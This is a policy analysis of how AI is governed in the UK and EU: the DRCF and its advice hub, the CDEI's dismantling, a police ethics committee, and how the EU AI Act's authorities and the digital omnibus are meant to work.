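Three regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020 to work together on online services: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection authority. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined as a full member in April 2021. The members' duties can conflict. For example, if Google limits the tracking of people across websites, their privacy may improve, but rival advertising companies may lose data they need to compete. The CMA and the ICO therefore worked together to monitor Google's plans for such changes.

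The DRCF cannot direct its members and is not directly accountable to Parliament, according to a 2022 briefing by the House of Lords Library. The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a core team of 16 people and back-office support from Ofcom. The heads of the member regulators take turns as chair. The government has provided money for particular projects, including £800,000 for a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, which the DRCF announced on its *News & Events* page in September 2025.

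Much of the joint work is research. In 2024/25 the members surveyed 4,000 consumers about generative AI and 750 organisations that develop or use it. The DRCF estimates that doing its AI research jointly saved each regulator about £200,000. Members also jointly explain how their rules fit together. For instance, the ICO and the CMA told AI developers that both sets of rules allow them to release a model openly or keep it closed.

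In March 2026 the four regulators published a paper on AI agents, which plan and act with little human direction. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises the paper's main point, that one agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time. For 2026/27 the DRCF (2026) plans a "Research Lab" to coordinate its members' studies, and a review of regulatory measures for managing AI risks.

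In 2024 the government identified thirteen regulators that should each take a strategic approach to AI, but only four of them belong to the DRCF. The Conservative peer Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, argues that several regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all". That is too harsh on the four members, which employ specialists and share what they learn. But the other nine include the regulator of medicines and medical devices and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. In the hospital triage example, the data protection authority would belong to the forum, while the body that held the test results and the body that knew which comparison to make would be outside it.

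### The AI and Digital Hub

From April 2024 to March 2025, the DRCF ran the AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot that gave firms free advice on questions that concerned at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) describes in unusual detail what happened when the regulators tried to produce a single answer.

To apply, a firm had to fill in a form describing a new or adapted product that used AI or digital technology, how the product would benefit the public or the economy, and the firm's regulatory problem. Staff often went back to the firm to work out what it needed to ask. Policy and legal specialists from all four regulators handled the applications, and one regulator led the drafting of each answer. Every regulator involved then had to approve the draft through its own procedure. Directors from the four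 regulators met every two weeks to resolve problems. The firm received informal advice that bound neither side. The DRCF also published eight anonymous case studies so that others could use the answers. One concerned AI in online health forums, which raised questions of data protection, online safety and consumer law.

The approval rule let each participating regulator veto the text. The regulators differed in how much risk they would accept, and the DRCF admits that agreeing on wording was difficult and that "fully cohesive responses" remained an ambition. This looks close to the negative coordination that Scharpf observed in German ministries, where each participant removes what it cannot accept. But the regulators had good reason to be cautious, since a firm might rely on even informal advice.

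The hub received 30 applications. Nine firms got a full answer, 11 got partial help, and ten got neither. The DRCF aimed to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Some of the delay came from firms that were hard to schedule or needed help with their questions. The rest came from the regulators, because some were still writing the relevant guidance and each had its own way of approving advice. Staff saved some time later in the year by sharing early drafts with one another, which revealed disagreements sooner.

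Some of the ten unsuccessful applicants did not meet the entry criteria, and others supplied too little information or stopped responding. The DRCF did not publish how many fell into each group. The evaluators also found that some applicants knew too little about the rules to know what to ask, while others struggled to describe a problem that involved more than one regulator. Any service that requires applicants to identify such a problem first has this weakness, because small firms that cannot do so may need the advice most.

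The firms that received help were mostly positive. One applicant said the company would otherwise have launched in Britain without knowing which rules existed. Another thought it now had an advantage over competitors, and a third decided to make the UK a priority market. The main complaint was about speed. Staff at the regulators reported closer working relationships and a better understanding of new technology. One said the pilot had helped them see themselves "not just as enforcers, but as enablers".

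The pilot cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up. That is about £63,000 for each of the 20 firms that received any help. A permanent service should cost less per firm because the set-up is already done, and the published cases may have helped other companies. Demand was also low. Only 30 firms applied during the year, although a marketing campaign for the hub was shown to LinkedIn users 3.1 million times.

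The DRCF largely judged its own work. It commissioned a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to carry out an independent evaluation based on interviews, documents and feedback, but wrote the public summary itself. It acknowledged the missed deadline, yet its conclusion still described the advice as "timely", which is hard to reconcile with a wait of three to five and a half months. The benefits it reported were firms' improved understanding, confidence and plans for growth. These are reasonable aims for an advice service, but they do not show whether any product became safer or fairer for its users.

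The evaluators recommended keeping the hub, expanding it modestly and adding short projects on particular topics. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, starting with AI agents. It said it would continue to offer informal advice, but the activities DRCF (2026) describes from the first series were group work: a call for input, a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. Firms there asked for common standards across regulators and clearer liability when an agent causes harm. Such events reach more companies for the money, but they are closer to consultation than to advice, and a firm with a legal question about its own product still needs an answer.

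### Whether cooperation should be a legal duty

In 2019, before the DRCF existed, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found gaps that no regulator's remit covered. It proposed a stronger coordinator than the DRCF, called the Digital Authority, which would have coordinated regulators and government departments, watched for new risks and supplied expert investigators.

The regulators themselves saw limits to a voluntary approach. In April 2021 the DRCF's three founding members suggested that the government consider giving digital regulators duties to consult and cooperate with one another. In December the Lords committee called the forum a "small step in the right direction" and proposed turning it into a Digital Regulation Board established by law. The board would have had an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. The committee also wanted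 to add more regulators and create legal arrangements for sharing information.

In March 2022, the government refused to create the board. According to the House of Lords Library, the government feared that a body with power to direct regulators would confuse their independence and accountability. It also argued that ministers and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' remits. In a Lords debate that July, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones praised the forum's work on auditing algorithms but argued for a statutory duty to cooperate.

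The government had a strong case against a board that could overrule its members. If stronger privacy protection weakened competition, an unelected board would have to decide which mattered more, although Parliament had given each task to a different regulator. This objection is much weaker against a duty to share information or to answer another regulator's concerns in writing, because each regulator would still make its own decision. The government itself accepted that some cases needed legislation and planned, for example, to make the CMA's digital markets unit consult other regulators where relevant.

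A duty would not have made the pilot's answers much faster, since all four members already wanted to take part. It would matter more for a regulator that was busy, short of money or outside the forum. Even then, the duty would need to cover specific kinds of information, and someone would need to be able to check that regulators followed it. Australian agencies withheld the warning about Robodebt even though they already had to share significant legal advice.

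The debate has since moved from cooperation between regulators to whether the country needs a single AI regulator. Computer Weekly reported that regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights they preferred a coordinating body, because AI is a general technology and sector regulators know their own fields. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to pharmaceuticals. She said nobody would dream of having no medicines regulator, even though medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights.

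The committee sided with her, and its report lists a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems with existing protection (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The report made 20 recommendations, including duties for AI developers as well as for the organisations that use their systems (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The government had two months from publication on 14 September to reply.

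The comparison with medicines supports having specialists and a power to refuse approval, but it is less useful for deciding what a new AI regulator should cover. A medicine is usually easy to recognise, whereas a lender's credit model is both an AI system and part of a financial service. The new regulator would therefore have to coordinate with the FCA and the ICO, which would again raise the question of a duty to cooperate.

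### The rise and break-up of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government launched the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in June 2018. Its original remit included anticipating gaps in the governance of AI and data, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. An advisory board of outside experts guided the centre's work. Neither the board nor the centre could demand documents from a company or stop a government project.

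Ministers originally planned to establish the centre in law as an independent body. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, endorsed that plan. It also concluded that the country needed no new AI regulator, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported. Part of the alternative was for the centre to advise the government and the existing regulators. But the government never established the centre in law. It remained a unit inside a ministry, so ministers could change its purpose, board and name without asking Parliament.

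The centre produced guidance, governance frameworks and tools for testing whether AI systems work as expected. It studied bias in algorithms, regularly surveyed public attitudes to data and AI, and helped write a standard for publishing information about government algorithms. The work was useful, but it is hard to tell how many decisions it changed, because departments could ignore the guidance without having to tell anyone.

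In September 2023 the government closed the advisory board without a public announcement. The Record noted that this was shortly before an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain hoped to lead discussion of longer-term dangers. The board had concentrated on present uses of AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) thanked its members for their "important role".

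A government spokesperson said the centre would draw on a wider pool of experts, including former board members. Marion Oswald, a law professor and former board member, replied that governments needed "expert, constructive, critical friends" more than ever, according to Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*. A pool can supply more varied expertise than a fixed board, but officials choose whom to consult and on what, whereas a standing board can raise subjects they would prefer to avoid.

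In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit said in its official notice that the new name better reflected its mission of helping organisations adopt AI responsibly, in support of innovation and economic growth. The new name dropped the word "ethics", and the unit's job now resembled its parent ministry's.

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year. Its *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced in January that the unit's teams would move to other parts of the science and technology ministry. Work on testing and certifying AI went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the public attitudes team went to the staff working on digital inclusion. The Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees government technology, was to set up a new Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

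The ministry wanted specialists to work close to the people adopting AI. That could make their advice more practical, because a specialist on a project team can object before the design is fixed. But these specialists also work for managers who want the project to succeed. An independent body established by law might not have given better advice, but the government would have needed Parliament's agreement to abolish it.

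### A police ethics committee that changed some projects

West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools for predicting crime and planning police work. In 2019 the force and its police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, created an ethics committee to examine the lab's projects. The commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) gave the committee the task of advising both the commissioner and the chief constable. Its members include academics, police representatives and members of the public, and Oswald has chaired it from the start.

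The committee has no budget or powers of its own. It meets about every three months and hears from the lab's staff. It then chooses from a short list of recommendations to the police: approve the project, approve it with minor or major changes, reject it, or provide more information. For a tool already in use, it can recommend a change in approach. The chief constable makes the final decision, and the commissioner's office publishes most of the papers and minutes.

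*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the advice made a difference. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six police and lab staff and ten community representatives, read the minutes and looked at two of the lab's tools. More recent examples come from the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, in which the committee, now renamed, describes its own work.

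| Project | What the committee questioned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicting who would commit serious violence | Its low accuracy | The police shelved it, partly because of the advice |
| Model predicting which offenders would commit more harmful crimes | Records of stop-and-searches in which officers found nothing | The lab removed them |
| The same offender model | Whether other data could reveal a person's ethnicity | The lab ran a test and reported that they could not |
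| The same offender model | A later plan to use data on suspects who had not been charged | Still under discussion in mid-2024 |
| Chatbot for non-emergency calls | Whether callers knew they were talking to software, and what would happen if it could not understand them | The force told callers and let them reach a person |
| Model estimating the risk from stalking | False alarms and missed cases | The panel asked to see it again after further work |

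The violence model shows how persistent questions can help even when the questioners do not find the fault. The model came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a national police project funded by the interior ministry, not the lab. Its presenters told the committee that it could predict with 54 per cent accuracy that a named person would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. Members repeatedly said this was not good enough. The code later turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was much lower.

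Police officers and lab staff confirmed several of these effects. One said there were "lots and lots of examples" of recommendations they had acted on. Another said the lab now warned colleagues that the committee would challenge a weak proposal, so the committee had some influence on projects before it saw them. A third complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which it had no authority to give or refuse. This complaint is convincing evidence of the committee's influence because the person who made it thought the committee had too much influence.

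The committee also missed problems. In late 2022 it received an evaluation of the model that predicts which offenders will go on to commit high-harm crimes. The model was right 92 per cent of the time, but only 38 per cent of the people it flagged went on to commit such crimes. The reported figures fit a group of 1,000 offenders, 54 of whom later commit a high-harm crime. The model would correctly flag 41 of them, miss 13 and wrongly flag another 66 people. Its overall accuracy is high because it correctly leaves the remaining 880 unflagged. The share of correct flags had fallen since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on this in the minutes of that meeting or later ones. Offender managers made little use of the model, which limited the harm, but the case shows why an ethics committee needs enough time and statistical knowledge to question a headline figure.

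Nobody systematically recorded whether the police followed each recommendation. Projects did not have to return to the committee once they were in use, so members seldom learned what happened to the people a tool had singled out. One member hoped that the police were not continuing projects without telling the committee, but "wouldn't want to put my house on it". Lab staff complained that recommendations sometimes came without reasons. The researchers recommended public records of each project's response to the advice, fixed points for tools to return for review, and an annual report.

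Two of the researchers belonged to the committee, including Oswald, who chaired it and led the study. They disclosed this, and colleagues with no direct link to the committee analysed the interviews with its members and the lab. The study also did not compare the police force with a similar one that had no committee. Its main finding still seems sound, because police staff supported it and the lab's own papers confirm that the lab removed the stop-and-search records. The annual report is weaker evidence, since the panel chose the examples and described its own influence on them.

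The committee's advice was never meant to stop West Midlands Police from using predictive tools, and it has not done so. In December 2025 the force said it was using four machine learning models to make predictions. One estimates the likelihood of knife crime in each square kilometre over the next four weeks.

The committee had some advantages over the CDEI. It examined particular tools, often before the police used them, and the people who built those tools had to come back and answer questions. The CDEI mostly wrote for organisations that did not have to reply. But the committee depended on a chief constable and a commissioner who wanted its advice, and either could have ignored it.

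### The transparency standard for government algorithms

In 2020 the CDEI recommended that public bodies should have to disclose algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about people. The government introduced a standard form for this the following year, which the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit described on its blog as one of the world's first initiatives of its kind. Organisations use the form to explain what a tool does, why they need it, what data it uses and how staff check its results. The government then publishes the record online.

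The standard was voluntary at first, and few organisations used it. In February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments, but only as policy, so a department that ignores it breaks no law. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress, reporting that public bodies had published only 33 records by that January. They have published more since, but the total can't show how complete the records are without a count of the systems that should have one. Dutch auditors used such a count to show that their country's algorithm register was nearly empty.

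The requirement also leaves out police forces and local councils, which make many decisions about individuals, although they can publish records if they choose. The West Midlands committee's papers contain much more about that force's tools than a standard form would, including the objections to them. A journalist or an equality body would need a register to find out that a system exists and papers like these to judge it.

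### The new Cabinet committee on AI

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the Cabinet committee's purposes as unlocking the opportunities of AI and managing it safely. The announcement did not name the committee's other members, describe its powers or say when it would first meet.

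Burnham was responding mainly to the risks of the most advanced models. He read MPs part of a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models, warned, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also said that the national cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that the MP Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The DRCF's everyday concerns, such as overlapping rules for a small company, may get less attention.

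Unlike a forum of regulators, a committee of ministers can agree on a bill, commit public money and bind the whole government to a decision. It can also bring in the departments responsible for health, policing and welfare, whose use of AI mostly lies outside the DRCF's work. The announcement included examples of such decisions, although Burnham did not need the new committee to make them. He asked the head of the civil service to commission a review of every department's cyber defences, and the government promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to require itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The four regulators could recommend steps like these but could not order a department to take them.

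Ministers could also take up the conflicts between regulators that the government declined in 2022 to hand to a statutory board. If data protection law and competition law imposed conflicting requirements on an AI company, the committee could propose changing one of the laws. It should not decide a particular case for the ICO or tell Ofcom to drop an investigation, since that would undermine the independence these regulators need to check the government.

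The committee's two purposes may conflict, and outsiders will find it hard to see how ministers balance them, since Cabinet committees normally meet in private and do not publish their minutes. The DRCF at least published how long its answers took and what they cost. Ministers would have to put a bill before Parliament and defend it in public to create the single regulator that the human rights committee wants, or to give existing regulators a duty to cooperate.

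## The EU AI Act: the authorities every member state must name

The European Union has no inspectors who could check every employer, hospital and police force that uses AI, so its AI Act of 2024 requires each of the 27 member states to name authorities to enforce most of the law at home. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the most versatile AI models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, which moved more of the enforcement to EU level. Most member states had still not finished naming their authorities.

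The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use it.

### Three kinds of authority

Every member state needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 70*, which gives the rule's current wording. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on sale or in use. Their name comes from product safety law, under which similar authorities remove dangerous toys from shops.

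Market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles them to the provider's documentation for a high-risk system and the data used to train and test it, through a remote connection if necessary. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only if other tests have not settled the question. They can also order changes, take a system off the market and impose fines.

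A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, but does not examine the systems itself. The Act calls these organisations notified bodies, and they must be independent of the companies they assess. Only some high-risk systems need an outside certificate, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. Providers of recruitment software assess their own systems, so the first outside examination may come only after someone complains.

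Article 77 gives powers to a third group, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities. They can obtain information and documents they need for their existing work and ask for a technical test of a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's tracker lists more than 200 such bodies across the EU, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

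Governments have only limited freedom in choosing who supervises the market.

| Use of AI | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety law, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product, unless the state names another and ensures coordination |
| High-risk AI that financial institutions use in their financial services | The financial supervisor, with a similar exception |
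| High-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections | The data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence |
| AI used by the EU's own institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education | The state's choice |

The joint European board of data protection authorities recommended in 2024 that governments make its members market surveillance authorities, in a statement quoted in *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). Few governments gave them the leading role. On the Future of Life Institute's list, ten states have chosen, or are expected to choose, a communications regulator as their main authority or contact point, while only Luxembourg's draft law puts the data protection authority alone in the lead. Communications regulators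 know how to deal with technology companies, but they have less experience with discrimination or government files on individuals, which were at the centre of the Dutch childcare scandal.

### Independence, staff and money

The Act has two standards of independence. The general rule requires authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties. It does not expressly bar a minister from serving as the authority, and Hungary gave the role to its minister for enterprise development. This mixes promotion and oversight even more than the Dutch draft law does.

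The standard is stricter for AI used in policing, border control, justice and elections. The authority overseeing these uses must meet the conditions that EU law sets for supervising police data, which bar its members from taking instructions from anyone. The stricter rule makes sense where the government itself uses the AI, but it does not cover public benefits, where the government was also the user in both the Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt.

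Member states must give these authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff. Between them, the staff must have a deep understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law. The Act sets no minimum budget or number of staff. Governments must review what the authorities need every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of the governments' own representatives, which may make recommendations.

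### The AI Office and the European AI Board

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and any mention of the office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies that make these models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on someone else's model, and for reports from whistleblowers, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

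The European AI Board has one representative from each member state. It helps national authorities cooperate, spreads expertise and advises on how to apply the Act, but it cannot order an authority to open a case, and it cannot overturn an authority's decisions. It resembles Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in this respect, except that membership of the Board is compulsory. Marcelin contrasts the Act with EU data protection law, under which national authorities must handle cross-border cases together through a "one-stop shop".

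A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office about dangerous models. National authorities can also ask the panel's members for help, though they may have to pay. Such help could be useful to a small country that cannot recruit its own specialists. An advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics meets at least twice a year.

### A recruitment tool, from complaint to fine

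An invented case about recruitment software shows how these bodies are supposed to work together. It is set in 2028 because the duties for such software start only in December 2027.

A company sells software that scores job applications. An employer in another member state reads only the applications with the highest scores. A woman who spent three years caring for a child applies and is rejected within minutes. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, so she knows that software was involved, unlike the patients in the hospital triage example.

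She complains to her country's market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can do this. But the authority has to evaluate the system only if it has sufficient reason to think the software poses a risk, and one rejection is little evidence of that. She therefore also writes to the equality body, which has received similar letters from other applicants and forwards them to the authority.

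The authority now opens an evaluation. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*, it must inform the equality body once it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, and cooperate fully with that body. The case could also have started with a report from the supplier. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights counts as one. The market surveillance authority would then have had to tell the equality body and the Commission.

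#### The documents and the test

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that the omnibus changed how an equality body requests a supplier's technical file. Equality bodies and other rights bodies could previously request documents and only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Now they must ask that authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and hand them over without undue delay.

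The new right is broader because it covers information as well as documents and no longer applies only to the Act's list of high-risk uses. It also spares companies several requests for the same file. But the equality body must now wait for another office to act, unless it can use a separate power under equality law to approach the company directly.

The file shows that the supplier compared the scores of men and women and found little difference, but nobody had examined career breaks. Because the documents do not show whether the software penalises breaks, the equality body asks for a test, which the market surveillance authority must organise with the equality body's close involvement. Staff submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one in each pair includes a three-year break. The software shortlists 300 of the applications without a break and 180 of those with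 one, so a break reduces an applicant's chances of being shortlisted by 40 per cent.

Suppose 20 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men who apply have had such a break. If they are otherwise equally qualified, the software will shortlist this share of each group:

Women: 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 18% = 27.6%

Men: 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 18% = 29.4%

The overall gap is less than two percentage points, which explains why the supplier's comparison looked harmless.

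If the suspicion had concerned ethnic origin, the employer would have needed sensitive data to check it. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and the omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The lawyers in the triage example would have had less reason to stop the hospital from combining data on patients' origin with their scores. But the permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

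#### The order and the fine

The market surveillance authority concludes that the supplier did not properly check its training data for bias. It orders the supplier to correct the software or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. Employers elsewhere in the EU use the same product, so the authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states.

If the supplier does not comply, the authority must restrict or ban the software on its national market and notify the others again. They and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must ensure that suitable restrictions apply in their own countries. If someone objects, the Commission decides.

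The authority can also impose a fine. *Article 99* caps fines for breaches of providers' and deployers' duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the omnibus extended this to somewhat larger ones. A supplier with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million would therefore pay at most €1.2 million. The applicant receives none of this money and would have to seek compensation under equality law, where the test results could help her.

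This procedure is much better than the arrangement in the triage example, because the authorities must share what they know and one of them can stop the system. But it has a large gap, because a tool that a supplier first put on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an older tool indefinitely.

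### The duty to consult another authority

The employer in this example may also have broken data protection law, perhaps by feeding applicants' social media posts into the software. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar overlap between authorities before the AI Act existed. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, restricted how Facebook's owner, now Meta, combined users' data from different apps and websites, treating a breach of data protection law as part of an abuse of market power. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could judge whether it had broken that law.

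The court ruled on 4 July 2023, in case C-252/21, that a competition authority may make such a finding if its own case requires it. But it must first check whether a data protection authority or the court has already decided on the same or similar conduct, and it may not contradict any such decision. It must consult the data protection authorities if the earlier decision is unclear, if they are already investigating, or if it suspects a breach that they have not examined. They must answer within a reasonable time. If they do not reply or do not object, the competition authority can continue.

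The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities, which had raised no objection. The judges based the duty on the EU treaties' principle of sincere cooperation, which binds all national authorities when they apply EU law. The duty should therefore also bind a market surveillance authority that suspects a breach of data protection law, although the court has not yet ruled on such a case.

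This is a sensible way to handle overlap because neither authority can block the other by staying silent. In Britain's AI and Digital Hub, by contrast, every regulator involved had to accept the text. However, the duty applies only to an authority that wants to act, and it does not require the data protection authority to volunteer what it knows.

Under the omnibus, rights bodies and market surveillance authorities must now exchange information where effective supervision requires it. Because EU regulations apply directly, this duty partly makes up for the Dutch draft law, which only allows authorities to share information. The Act is weaker on cooperation between market surveillance authorities in the same country, where it mostly requires governments to "facilitate coordination".

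### How governments have performed

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice without putting it into law.

A state with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role as the central contact for the Commission and for other countries' authorities. Marcelin reports that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. The list marks three of these entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption.

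On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both market surveillance and notifying authorities. Another 12 had named only one of the two, or had only a draft law or an announcement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. All 27 had listed their rights bodies. This was much easier because those bodies already existed and governments did not need to give them new staff.

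The Commission's list and the institute's count measure slightly different things, because a country can pass a law without completing its notification to the Commission, or notify the Commission before passing the law. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta are among the institute's nine but are not on the Commission's list. Latvia is on the list, although the institute found only a government report recommending who should do the job.

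Some doubt remains even about countries rated "clear". The institute gives that rating to Denmark, which passed a law naming three authorities in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that people there had no way to file complaints. The rating and the report could both be right if the 2025 law did not cover the duties on chatbots and manipulated images that began to apply on 2 August 2026.

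The number of states with both authorities has probably risen since June. Poland's bill had passed the lower house by then, and Greece was expecting a draft law. Progress was slow elsewhere, including in the Netherlands. The June figures are only a rough guide to the position in December 2026. The Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that has missed the deadline.

#### Why another count reaches 2,000

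The law firm CMS gives a very different picture in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which would mean an average of 74 per country. The number is so high mostly because of the rule that existing product authorities also supervise AI in the products they oversee. An office that inspects lifts or toys can therefore become an AI authority without anyone deciding that it should specialise in AI. Some countries also have separate offices for each region.

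The two kinds of count are compatible because one counts offices and the other counts countries that have completed a legal task. A country can have dozens of product inspectorates and still have nobody in charge of recruitment software. CMS warns that so many authorities may apply the rules differently. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* introduces a database of the main regulators in each country.

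### What the digital omnibus changed

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
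| At least one national test environment for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images without consent or child abuse images | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules by 16 months. The technical standards that companies need were late, and so were the national authorities. Governments that missed their own deadline therefore contributed to the delay for the companies and agencies they were supposed to supervise.

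The omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. The second consists of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These powers applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

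National authorities still supervise several fields in the first group, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise systems provided by police forces and border agencies, and those that financial institutions provide for their financial services. Recruitment is not one of these exceptions, so the AI Office supervises recruitment software sold by the company that made the underlying model, while a national authority supervises software that a start-up builds on another company's model. An employer that buys the model maker's software still answers to the national authority, so one complaint could lead to two investigations.

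For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, enter business premises, question staff and order a company to keep records. It can accept binding promises from a company in place of a penalty, or fine it, including daily until it obeys. It must publish its final decisions. The Commission has drafted more detailed rules of procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* discusses.

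A national authority that suspects a breach in such a system can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it will not. It must warn the national authority before banning or restricting a system in that country.

### For and against supervision from Brussels

The best argument for the change is that a chatbot's problems may come from its underlying model. The AI Office can examine the model and the product together, while a national authority would see mainly the product. Without a central supervisor, 27 countries could also investigate the same chatbot and reach different conclusions. People in Austria or Greece now have somewhere to complain about these systems, even if their government has not named an authority.

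The arguments about large platforms are similar. The Commission already supervises them under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess the risks of their services. Separate national investigations into the AI inside those services could duplicate or contradict that work.

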